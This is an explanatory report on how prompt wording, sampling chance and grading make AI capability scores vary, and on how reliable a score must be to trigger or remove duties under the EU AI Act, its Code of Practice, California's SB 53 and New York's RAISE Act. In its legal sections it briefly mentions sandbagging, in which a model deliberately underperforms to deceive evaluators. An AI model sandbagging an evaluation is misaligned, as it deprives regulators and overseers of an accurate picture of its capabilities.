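# Prompt sensitivity and run-to-run variance in AI capability scores, and how reliable a score must be to trigger a legal duty

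## What a capability score is and what makes it reliable

A capability score is a number that summarises how well an AI model did on a test, usually the share of tasks it solved. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between models. Some laws and company safety policies now also attach obligations to what a model can do, and a test result may be the evidence for that. Most tests are automated, with software that gives the model hundreds or thousands of questions, collects the answers and marks them. The same model can get a different score on the same test when someone rewords the instructions, runs the test again, uses different hardware or changes how the answers are marked.

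### From one question to a score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together nine countries and the European Union to work on testing methods. *Best Practice* (2026), its guide for outside evaluators, defines a test item as a single question and a trial as one attempt at it. It defines the evaluation protocol as the full set of procedures for choosing items, formatting prompts, querying the model and scoring its responses.

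One of the 200 questions on a hypothetical chemistry test is: "A technician dissolves 5.85 grams of table salt in water and makes the solution up to 500 millilitres. What is its concentration in moles per litre?" The right answer is 0.2.

The evaluator's software wraps each question in a prompt before sending it to the model. The prompt might include an opening line about chemistry, two worked examples, and an instruction to finish with the word "Answer" and a number. Another evaluator would have chosen these additions differently.

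The model then writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs the model picks one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters that pick. At temperature zero the software should always take the most probable token, but NAAIMES warns that outputs still vary, for instance because of how the provider groups many users' requests into batches. So the model may get the salt question right in eight attempts out of ten and answer 0.1 in the other two because it fails to account for the technician making only half a litre.

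The grader is whatever marks the answer. Here it could be a fixed rule that finds the number after "Answer", compares it with 0.2, and returns 1 or 0. The rule takes little compute and gives the same reply the same mark every time, but it can reject a correct reply. One that ends "so the solution is 200 millimolar" is correct but gets a 0 because it has no "Answer" line. A second model, given the correct answer and told to judge the reply, would probably accept it, but may mark the same reply differently on another day. For essays or research plans, no fixed rule exists, so a person or a model has to mark against a written rubric.

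In some tests, the model acts as an agent and takes many steps to complete a task, such as repairing a faulty program. Software called a scaffold gives the model tools, a memory and repeated turns. The grader may be a test program that checks whether the repaired code works. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term "transcript" for the complete record of such a trial, including the outputs, tool calls and intermediate results. Its engineers run several trials of each task because outputs vary between runs.

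At the end there are 200 marks, and the score is their average. If 120 of them are 1, the score is 60%.

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluator combined repeated attempts. Suppose Model A always solves 80 of the 200 items, has an independent 50% chance of solving another 80 on each attempt, and never solves the last 40. If it attempts each item three times and the evaluator averages the results, it scores about 60%. If the evaluator counts an item as solved when any of the three attempts succeeds (a rule called pass@3), it scores about 75%. Both scores are correct, but the first describes what a user gets from one attempt, while the second describes what a user gets who can try three times and recognise a right answer.

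### True score and error

Exam designers have studied the reliability of scores for a century, and AI testing borrows their simplest model, classical test theory. It treats an observed score as a true score plus a random error that averages out to zero over many repetitions. The true score is therefore the average over endless repetitions, which nobody ever observes. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that nearly every AI evaluation that reports an average accuracy relies on this model, mostly without stating it.

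The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) holds that there is no universally correct definition of what counts as repeating a measurement. The investigator decides which conditions may vary from one repetition to the next, and those conditions become the sources of error. The testing standards of the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and its partner bodies apply this to exam questions in the chapter *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014). If the questions stand for a larger domain of similar ones, the variation in scores from one version of the exam to the next counts as error.

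A single percentage can hide the difference between two quantities. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of questions like them. For the chemistry test, benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on these 200 items, and generalized accuracy is how well it does on chemistry questions of this kind. Readers of the score, including regulators, nearly always want to know the generalized accuracy.

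The standard error puts a size on the uncertainty. It is the typical distance between a measured score and the true score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual way to compute it, which starts by imagining that the test's authors drew their questions at random from an endless pool. For marks of 0 and 1, with p the share correct and n the number of items,

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n ).

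With p = 0.6 and n = 200, the standard error is √0.0012, or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, from about 53% to 67%. If people repeated the test many times with newly drawn questions, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true score. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many questions, so 800 questions would bring it to about 1.7 points.

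That margin covers only one source of error, the 200 marks. The formula assumes that the items are independent draws, which five questions about one passage are not, and it leaves out everything that stayed fixed during the test, such as the prompt. The full margin has to combine several such errors, so it is larger.

### What a second run reveals

Suppose the evaluator runs the chemistry test twice on the same model, changing nothing in between, and gets 58% (116 correct) and then 62% (124 correct). Is a difference of four percentage points large enough to be a concern?

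For Model A it should not. About 40 of its 80 coin-toss items will change from right to wrong or from wrong to right between any two runs. These changes mostly cancel out, but the scores still differ by four points or more in nearly one in four pairs of runs.

A hypothetical Model B always solves the same 120 items and always fails the other 80, so it scores 60% on every run. As an estimate of how Model B handles chemistry questions in general, that score still has a standard error of 3.5 points, the same as one run of Model A, because another draw of 200 questions might have contained more or fewer that Model B can solve. Rerunning the same items shows how much the score varies through chance in the model's answers, but not how much it depends on which questions were drawn.

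Miller makes the same split algebraically. The variance of a score (the square of its standard error) is the sum of a part that comes from which questions were chosen for the test and a part that comes from the model's inconsistency on each question. Repeated attempts shrink only the second part. For Model A, averaging two runs lowers the standard error from 3.5 points to 3.1, and no number of further runs will take it below 2.6. Treating two runs of 200 items as one run of 400 is an easy mistake, and it would give a standard error of 2.4 points, which is too low.

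For someone who cares only about these 200 items, by contrast, Model B's score has no error and Model A's has an error of about 2.2 points. The simple formula therefore overstates the uncertainty, as NIST also notes.

Test-retest reliability is an older term for how closely results agree when the same test-takers repeat a test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, defines it as the correlation between a group of models' scores the first time they take a test and their scores the second time. This correlation estimates the reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation among scores that reflects real differences between models. The correlation can't be calculated from one model's scores of 58 and 62, and its value depends heavily on which models are in the group.

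The correlation between two runs of a test depends heavily on how far apart the models' scores are, even when the test is equally noisy. In an invented example, five models score 30, 45, 58, 70 and 85 on the first run and 33, 42, 62, 68 and 84 on the second, which gives a correlation of 0.99. Five other models score 56, 57, 58, 59 and 60 on the first run. Chance moves them by the same amounts, to 59, 54, 62, 57 and 59, but their correlation is only 0.16.

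A test can have an excellent reliability coefficient because it ranks weak and strong models correctly, yet be too imprecise to place a single model on the correct side of a 60% threshold. The error in points, which psychometricians call the standard error of measurement, is more useful for that. Harvill, in *Standard Error of Measurement*, recommends using it to draw an easily understood band around an individual's score. It equals the standard deviation of the observed scores multiplied by the square root of one minus the reliability. With a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90, Stanford AIMS Lab calculates an error of about 1.6 points, so two models less than about 3 points apart may swap places when the test is repeated.

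### The same set-up and a different one

Error in AI models' scores often does not average away as the reasoning above assumes, and this is Jo and Wilson's main objection to applying human test theory unchanged. They write the observed score as the true score plus random error and three systematic shifts, caused by the phrasing of the question, settings such as temperature, and the surrounding context. If a model habitually ignores the instruction to finish with "Answer", the rule-based grader will mark it down on every run, so the two runs will agree closely even though both scores are too low.

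If we define the true score as the average over all natural phrasings of each question, the shifts caused by phrasing cancel by definition. But a benchmark normally contains one phrasing per question, so the shifts don't cancel unless someone deliberately varies the phrasing.

Metrology, the science of measurement, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. In the international vocabulary maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), repeatability is the precision of a measurement under fixed conditions. JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement* lists these as the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place, over a short period of time. Reproducibility is precision when such conditions differ. *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a teaching page from the French agronomy institute AgroParisTech, mentions other locations and other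 operators. It places intermediate precision between the two, where the same laboratory measures again over a longer time and may have new staff or recalibrated equipment.

In AI testing, the 58% and 62% are evidence about repeatability, because one team got both scores in one afternoon with the same prompt and provider. If a second team then writes its own prompt, rents the model from another provider and gets 51%, that is evidence about reproducibility, and rerunning the first set-up a hundred times would not have predicted it. The condition that measurements be repeated over a short period of time matters because a company that serves a model over the internet can change its configuration, so the "same" model in March and in June may not be the same object of measurement.

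JCGM adds that a condition counts as a repeatability condition only with respect to a specified set of conditions. For AI tests, this means that a claim to have repeated a test has no clear meaning until the evaluator lists what stayed fixed. NAAIMES accordingly asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all protocol settings.

The table gives the main sources of variation and whether an unchanged rerun would expose each of them.

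| Source of variation | What can differ | Does an unchanged rerun expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Which 200 questions, out of all similar ones, are in the test | No |
| Prompt wording and format | Instructions, layout, worked examples, required form of the answer | No |
| Chance in the model's sampling | Which token the software picks at each step | Yes |
| Serving hardware and software | Batching of requests, reduced numerical precision, provider's limits on text length | Partly: batching effects may show, a fixed degraded version will not |
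| Scaffold | Tools, memory, number of steps, time or money allowed | No, though it may amplify chance from earlier steps |
| Grader | Fixed rule, test program, person or model; strictness of the rubric | Only the inconsistency of a person or model, never a constant bias |

### Reliability and validity

A score can pass all of these checks and still measure the wrong thing. Reliability is consistency, while validity is whether the test measures what the evaluator says it measures, which NAAIMES calls the measurement construct. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. Similarly, if a test's questions and answers were in a language model's training data, the model can recite them and score high every time. Position bias, a grading model's tendency to prefer whichever of two answers it reads first, also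 produces consistent errors, and two graders that share it can agree closely.

An invalid test can also lower a score. Anthropic describes a case in which a model failed a task as written although it had found a better solution for the user.

A test must be somewhat reliable to be valid, because results that vary at random cannot support any claim about a particular model. But even a perfectly reliable test can be invalid. Adding items and runs makes a score more reliable, but if the score is invalid, this only makes people more confident in it.

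"Reliable" can also describe the AI system rather than the test, which causes some confusion. A Princeton group commenting on NIST's draft guidance for evaluators used "reliability" to mean how dependably an agent works, with metrics from safety-critical engineering. An agent that succeeds on a task only half the time can still have a very reliable score, because repeated evaluations with enough trials will each give about 50%.

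Validity is hard to establish when a test cannot safely measure the capability of concern directly. A law or safety policy may refer to whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon, while the test may consist of 200 questions about concentrations and reaction yields. Careful repetition can establish that the model scores 60% on those questions, within a known margin. Experts must judge separately, from their knowledge of the chemistry and of the people who might misuse it, whether that score indicates anything about the model's ability to help build a weapon.

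## Which legal obligations depend on a score

Under the laws covered here, whether a duty applies depends mostly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and in the United States also on the developer's revenue. None of these laws imposes a duty when a model reaches a set score on a named test. Scores are still evidence when a company disputes its model's legal classification, and they can exempt the company from some duties under an EU code of practice. Companies also use scores to apply safety policies that the law now requires them to publish.

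### Classification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from very advanced capabilities. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model can be classified as posing systemic risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The model can have "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with suitable tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". Or the Commission can decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. Those criteria also include benchmarks and evaluations, as Vanschoren (2025) notes in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*,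 a study for the Commission's science service.

Under Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act does not specify whose records count, which benchmarks to use, or how close a score must be to qualify as a match.

Article 51 avoids this difficulty by presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. Rewording a prompt does not change the amount of compute used in training, and a company can count it before it has a finished model to test. Commission guidelines may require providers to notify before training ends, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary. But compute is only a proxy for capability, since two models trained with equal compute can differ a lot in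 ability if one had better training data.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider may argue in the same notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission rejects arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that companies may also contest the presumption itself. The burden of proof is on the provider, so an imprecise test should count against it. If the provider submits a low score with a wide margin of error, the Commission can reasonably answer that the true score might be much higher.

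The Act gives the Commission power to add benchmarks to the compute threshold. *Recital 111*, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, states that these benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The recital therefore addresses the validity of the benchmarks but sets no standard for how consistent their scores must be.

It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model because of its capabilities. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but its official pages on Articles 51 and 52 describe only the procedure and name no models.

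Outside experts Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose a benchmark trigger in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. Each model would be tested on knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Principal component analysis, a statistical method that compresses many correlated scores into a few underlying dimensions, would supply the weights for combining the results into one number. The threshold would be based on the combined score of a reference model. They use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example but leave the choice to the enforcement authority, and they recommend updating the tests and the threshold every six months.

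The proposal is an expert opinion that the Commission has not adopted. It would make a legal classification depend directly on measurement error, because any error in the reference model's score would shift the threshold for every other model. To save effort, models that do poorly on individual benchmarks would not take the full set, so one bad prompt at that stage could cause a missed trigger (an obligation not imposed on a model at or above the threshold). Because providers would also benefit from a low score, the proposal includes measures against sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

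The opposite error, a false trigger, imposes an obligation on a model that is below the threshold. Vanschoren argues that labelling too many models burdens developers, especially small ones, while labelling too few leaves serious dangers unaddressed. He adds that a high capability score is not the same as high risk, and he would combine capability triggers with benchmarks that test for specific harms.

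These questions have become more pressing since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the office can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some of them covered independent external evaluations, and the office may test the model itself if the answers are insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The provider's score may then be compared with one from a team that used different prompts and software.

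### The Code of Practice's comparison rule

Much of the detail on how to comply is in a voluntary code that independent experts wrote and published in July 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but adhering to it is not conclusive proof. Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means.

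The clearest score-based rule is in the chapter that xAI also signed, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Appendix 2.2 allows a provider to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider makes this judgement separately for each systemic risk, such as the risk of enabling chemical attacks, and three conditions must all hold:

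- Having gone through the required process of identifying risks, the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model's scores on relevant, state-of-the-art, "light-weight" benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The provider may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
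- The provider knows of no difference between the models, for instance in architecture, behavioural tendencies or safeguards, that it could reasonably foresee raising the risk materially. It also has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is materially higher.

The reference model must also meet certain conditions. Either it was on the market before the chapter was published, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its report. The provider must have enough insight into how the reference model works, which the Code assumes is the case for a company's own models. There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

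The exemption for older models is generous. *AI Act Documents*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the advanced models the chapter covers. All three were on the market before July 2025, so each meets the first condition for a reference model without having completed the Code's assessment.

A provider whose model qualifies has fewer duties:

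- It need not have independent outside experts evaluate the model for that risk (Appendix 3.5).
- It need not give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5).
- It can skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office, provided the model qualifies for every risk identified (Measure 7.6).
- It need not publish a summary of that report (Measure 10.2).

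The provider must still assess the risks itself, file the report before release and justify in it how the model meets the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another reference or take on the full set of duties.

Of the three conditions, only the benchmark condition depends on a number. A score that is wrong by a few points can remove an outside evaluation that might have found a problem the company's own tests missed.

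### What counts as a negligible margin

A literal reading of "all lower than or equal to" would make the rule almost useless. Suppose a reference model and a new model are equally capable, and both behave like Model A from the previous section, with an average score of 60% on the 200 chemistry questions. Chance in the answers gives each score a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and the difference between them a standard error of about 3.2. The new model will score higher in roughly 47% of comparisons. If the provider uses five such benchmarks and their errors are independent, an equally capable model will score lower than or equal to the reference model on all five only about 4% of the time.

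The words "within a negligible margin of error" allow for this, apparently by letting a model pass when it scores slightly higher than the reference model. But the same appendix also requires signatories to add "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to account for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. That margin makes a model harder to clear. The Code doesn't specify the size of either margin.

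One way to make them compatible is to look at the true difference between the models. The provider would first decide how large an increase on the benchmark would materially raise the risk, and then show that the true difference is very probably smaller than that. Say an increase of five points would matter and the new model scores two points higher in a single comparison. The 95% interval for the difference then extends from about −4 to +8 points, so the provider has not shown that the increase is immaterial. With ten runs of each model and the same average difference, the interval shrinks to about 0 to +4, and the model passes. (This counts only chance in the answers, so a real margin would have to be wider.)

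This reading gives providers a reason to measure carefully, because an imprecise test can't clear a model. If providers instead treat any difference inside the margin of error as negligible, a small, noisy test is the easiest to pass. The Code's text does not clearly rule out this second approach, although the required safety margin and the rule's purpose both weigh against it.

Small increases could also add up. The appendix is unclear about whether a model that qualified as similarly safe can become the reference for the next one. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped outside evaluation arguably hasn't. If such models can be references, five successive releases that each gain two points would end ten points above the original model, and the provider might never have had to commission an outside evaluation.

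### What the Code means by rigour

The benchmarks in the comparison must meet the Code's standards for model evaluations. The overall standard is "high scientific and technical rigour" (Appendix 3.1), and it has three parts, which Samwald and colleagues define in a glossary.

Internal validity means that results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from flaws in method. A provider can show this, for example, by using large enough samples, testing for statistical significance, and keeping test questions out of the training data. It can also rerun evaluations several times under different conditions, changing individual parts such as the strength of the prompts, and report how well human markers agree.

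External validity means the results are a usable proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. Evidence for it can be a record of how the test environment differs from the real world.

In the Code, reproducibility means that evaluators can get consistent results with the same input data, code, techniques and conditions, so that others can check them. This is closer to what metrologists call repeatability, since they use reproducibility, as described in the previous section, for what happens when the conditions change. The Code covers deliberate changes to the conditions under internal validity. An evaluator can therefore go some way towards showing reproducibility in the Code's sense just by rerunning an identical set-up.

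The Code sets no minimum number of questions or runs, no maximum standard error and no required reliability coefficient, and the methods in its glossary are examples of what a provider may do. Its figures on evaluations concern other matters. It treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, and it requires the report to the AI Office to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A regulator who thinks a score is too noisy would have to argue that the sample was not "large enough" or that the method was not state of the art.

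This vagueness is defensible because test methods change quickly and no fixed minimum suits every test. Requiring, say, 500 questions makes sense for a multiple-choice test but would rule out most tests of long agent tasks, where each task is expensive to build. The Code could still require every provider to report a margin of error and how it was calculated, but it does not do so explicitly.

### American state laws and companies' own thresholds

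California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its heaviest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to be closer to California's law and uses the same two thresholds. Both laws use compute and revenue, rather than test scores, to determine which companies they cover and which have the main duties.

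Scores matter at a later stage. SB 53 requires large developers, which it identifies by compute and revenue, to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its own thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the framework.

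Companies mostly define capability thresholds in words rather than scores. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices meaningful help that lets them create a known threat. No benchmark measures that directly. Staff run a range of tests and judge whether the combined results mean the model has reached the threshold, so a noisy score can affect the decision even though no written rule specifies how.

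The EU Code requires measurable thresholds, which SB 53 does not. Under Measure 4.1, signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached. The provider may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable after adding a safety margin. Otherwise, it must restrict or withhold the model, or add safeguards and assess it again. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published a template for such frameworks based largely on the Code (METR, 2025). The template has a separate section on similarly safe or safer models, so companies that use it can also write the comparison rule into their policies.

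### A fixed threshold or another model

A score can trigger or remove a legal duty by crossing a fixed threshold or by how it compares with another model's score. The rules above differ in which test they use.

| Rule | What counts | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51(2) | Training compute | Fixed: 10^25 operations | Presumption of high-impact capabilities |
| AI Act, Article 3(64) | Capabilities | The most advanced models | Classification as a model with systemic risk |
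| Code, Appendix 2.2 | Benchmark scores, with other conditions | A safe reference model | Removes outside evaluation and some reporting |
| Code, Commitment 6 | Capabilities | Any model whose parameters anyone can download | Removes security duties if the model is inferior |
| Code, Measure 4.1 | Capabilities, sometimes with other measures | Tiers the company defines | Safeguards, or no release |
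| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Training compute and revenue | Fixed: 10^26 operations, $500 million | Published safety framework |

The two types are vulnerable to different errors. With a fixed threshold, only one model's score is uncertain, but any constant bias shifts that score by its full amount. If the rule-based grader on the chemistry test marks down every reply without an "Answer" line, a model with a true score of 62% may get 57% on every run and stay below a 60% threshold.

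Such biases can cancel when two models are compared. If both models lose five points to the same grader, the difference between their scores is still correct. The biases won't cancel if only one model tends to leave out the line. Chance errors in the two scores also add up, so the difference had a standard error of 3.2 points rather than 2.2.

The cancelling also works only if the evaluator tests both models in the same way. Suppose a provider takes the reference model's score of 60% from a report published a year earlier, then tests its new model with a different prompt and gets 56%. The new model appears weaker, but if the reference model would have scored only 51% with that prompt, the new model is five points stronger. A provider that relies on Appendix 2.2 should therefore retest the reference model alongside the new one.

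That can be hard in practice, because the reference model may have been withdrawn or the company may have altered the version it serves. The glossary defines "model" in comparisons as a single model version, so a company can't combine the weaknesses of several versions into one reference or switch versions between benchmarks. The Code sets no benchmark or margin for the security exemption in Commitment 6, although the safety of a model's parameters may depend on the result.

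### Typical performance or the best attainable

A score can estimate what a model usually does or the best it can do with skilled help. Suppose a company's policy sets a threshold of 70% on the chemistry test. Model A scores 60% on single attempts and 75% under pass@3, so whether it meets the threshold is unclear until the policy states which score counts.

The Code points toward measuring a model's best attainable performance. Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which is technical work to bring out the full range of capabilities that people can likely attain with the model. Samwald and colleagues list more computing time per answer, better scaffolds and tools, further training, and improved prompts as ways to do this. Providers must minimize the risk of under-elicitation, where the test shows less than the model can do, and the risk that the model deceives evaluators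 by underperforming.

The Code also sets two minimums for elicitation effort. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and the tools and software that the provider expects the model to be used with. So a test of the risk from well-funded professional attackers needs more work on prompts and scaffolds than a test of the risk from novices. These minimums make "best attainable" less open-ended, because the evaluator has a particular kind of user to imitate.

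Averaging scores over natural prompts gives a fair estimate of a model's typical performance, even if some of the prompts are awkward. But it underestimates the best performance the model can reach, because the awkward prompts lower the average. That is presumably why the safety margin in Measure 4.1 covers under-elicitation as well as other uncertainties.

For the comparison rule, the effort should be high and equal for both models. If a provider spends two months improving prompts for its reference model and two days on the new one, the reference model's score will rise more, and the new model will look safer than it is. The provider has a financial reason to make this mistake, because passing removes the outside evaluation that might have caught it.

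Evaluators can also overestimate a model's score. If they run Model A ten times with one prompt and report the highest score, they will report about 63% on average, although the model's true score on a single attempt is 60%. The extra three points come from choosing the luckiest run. Choosing the best of several prompts is legitimate elicitation, because someone misusing the model could do the same, but luck will usually inflate the best prompt's score too. The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure the final score on another.

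## Measuring how far prompt wording and format move a score

To measure how much a score depends on the prompt, an evaluator can write several prompts that mean the same thing, run them all on the same items and compare the results. On the chemistry test, one prompt might ask the model to finish with the word "Answer" and a number, another might ask for the final value on a line of its own, and a third might put the instructions after the question. The grader has to be able to read every answer format the prompts ask for.

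The prompts should be ones that a competent evaluator could plausibly have written, because the aim is to learn how much the evaluator's choice among them affects the score. Someone also has to check that the rewording didn't change the question or its correct answer. In *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a judge model checked 100 samples of each kind of change on each benchmark, and three experts labelled samples of the riskiest changes, such as typos and merged words. The changed question kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

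The evaluator then holds the model version, temperature, items and grader fixed and records one mark per item per prompt. Suppose ten prompts on the chemistry test give scores of 52, 55, 57, 58, 60, 61, 62, 63, 65 and 67%. The mean is 60%, the standard deviation is 4.6 percentage points, and the range from lowest to highest, which many papers call the "spread", is 15 points.

Part of that variation would occur even if the evaluator used one prompt ten times. If the model behaves like Model A, whose answers to 80 of the 200 questions are coin tosses, that part has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Variances add, so the part due to the prompts has a standard deviation of √(4.6² − 2.2²), or about 4 points. To make this correction, the evaluator has to run at least one of the prompts several times.

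On a small test, chance alone can look like a large prompt effect. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight models on questions from the US law school admission test, using three different prompts. One small model scored 53%, 60% and 70% on a set of 77 questions, an apparent 17-point effect. On 1,037 questions from other editions of the test, the same model scored 63%, 62% and 63% with the same prompts.

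### What the table of marks shows

The 2,000 marks from ten prompts and 200 items hold more information than the ten scores. Romanou and colleagues use such a table to split the variance of the marks into two parts. Let q be the share of prompts under which the model solves a given item. Then

total variance = variance of q across items + average of q × (1 − q).

The first part is large when the model always solves some items and always fails others. The second is large when the model's answer to the same item changes between right and wrong as the prompt changes. Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the second part divided by the total, which reached about half for some models.

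That figure is an upper bound, as they acknowledge, because they ran each prompt only once and so could not separate the effect of the prompt from chance in the model's answers. Model A, for example, would get a brittleness of about 42% even if rewording had no effect on it, because its marks have a total variance of 0.24 and its 80 coin-toss items contribute 0.10 of that to the second part. The bound should be tighter for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at temperature zero.

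A model can also be highly brittle without its score moving much. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), tested four models and found that a single prompt was rarely the best or the worst on every example. The interaction between prompt and example accounted for 54% of the per-example variability. These changes mostly cancel when averaged over many examples. If a prompt makes a model fail in the same way on every example, the error doesn't cancel, however many examples are added.

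### Why the range grows with the number of prompts

Adding prompts can widen the range of scores but never narrow it, while the standard deviation stabilizes. The table shows the expected range if scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Prompts tried | Expected range, in standard deviations | Expected range, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
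| 10 | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| 30 | 4.1 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

A range is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts were tested. A study with 30 prompts would give a very different range for the same model than Ku's three. Researchers still tend to emphasize the range, often the largest they found on any task, so the best-known figures in this field are the extreme ones.

### The early figures

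In 2023, Sclar and colleagues published FormatSpread, the usual reference for format sensitivity. They varied formatting that should not matter, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. Sadrieh recounts that in the open models of that time, accuracy could differ by up to 76 points between two formats with the same meaning.

The typical effect was much smaller. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, reports that the spread for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 across 53 tasks and 320 formats had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. If each task's spread covers all 320 formats and scores are roughly normal, a spread of 6.4 points corresponds to a standard deviation of little more than one point.

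Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between the worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 characters including the comma, the hash sign and the line break. Their main benchmark was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions on school and university subjects. Accuracy was lower with the worst character than with the best by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. They could rank any of the models first by choosing the character.

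OpenAI's GPT-4o scored from 33.0% to 78.6% depending on the character between the examples, a range of 45.6 points. The two lowest scores came from a question mark (33.0%) and a colon (48.9%). Without those two, the lowest score is 61.0% and the range is 17.6 points. An evaluator is unlikely to choose a question mark to separate examples. The line break, an ordinary choice, gave 67.1%, close to the average of 69.3%.

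Su and colleagues also had to rewrite the rule that extracts GPT-4o's answers, because the standard one misread them. Replies that the new rule still misread could account for some of the remaining range.

The paper concludes that larger models are no more robust, though its results are more mixed. Between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, the range fell from 18.3 to 16.1 points on MMLU and from 5.8 to 2.6 on a set of school science questions, but rose from 29.1 to 40.0 on a set of common-sense questions.

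### Answers the grader cannot read

Many of the largest effects occur because models answer in a form the grader cannot read. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, gave four open models seven sets of 200 questions. Each model answered every question five times under each of five instructions for the answer's format, such as plain text or JSON, a data format that programs can read.

The average range over the seven sets was 2.4 points for Qwen 2.5 72B, 22 for Mistral 7B, 55 for Gemma 2 9B and 76 for Microsoft's Phi-4. When asked for JSON, Phi-4 usually began its reply with a line of code-formatting marks. The extraction rule could read only 2.8% of its answers, so its accuracy was 0.7%. Across all combinations of model, question set and format, accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the share of readable answers. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning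 in the format that asked for it before the answer.

A score of 0.7% is almost no evidence of what Phi-4 knows, though it would matter to a company whose software needs valid JSON. For a capability test, it makes sense to fix the grader or the instruction and run the test again. The benchmark's own prompt may also cause the problem. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found that four of ten models misinterpreted a placeholder in one benchmark's prompt. Two returned mostly empty answers, one copied the placeholder, and one continued writing the instructions. All four gave valid answers once the auditors removed the placeholder.

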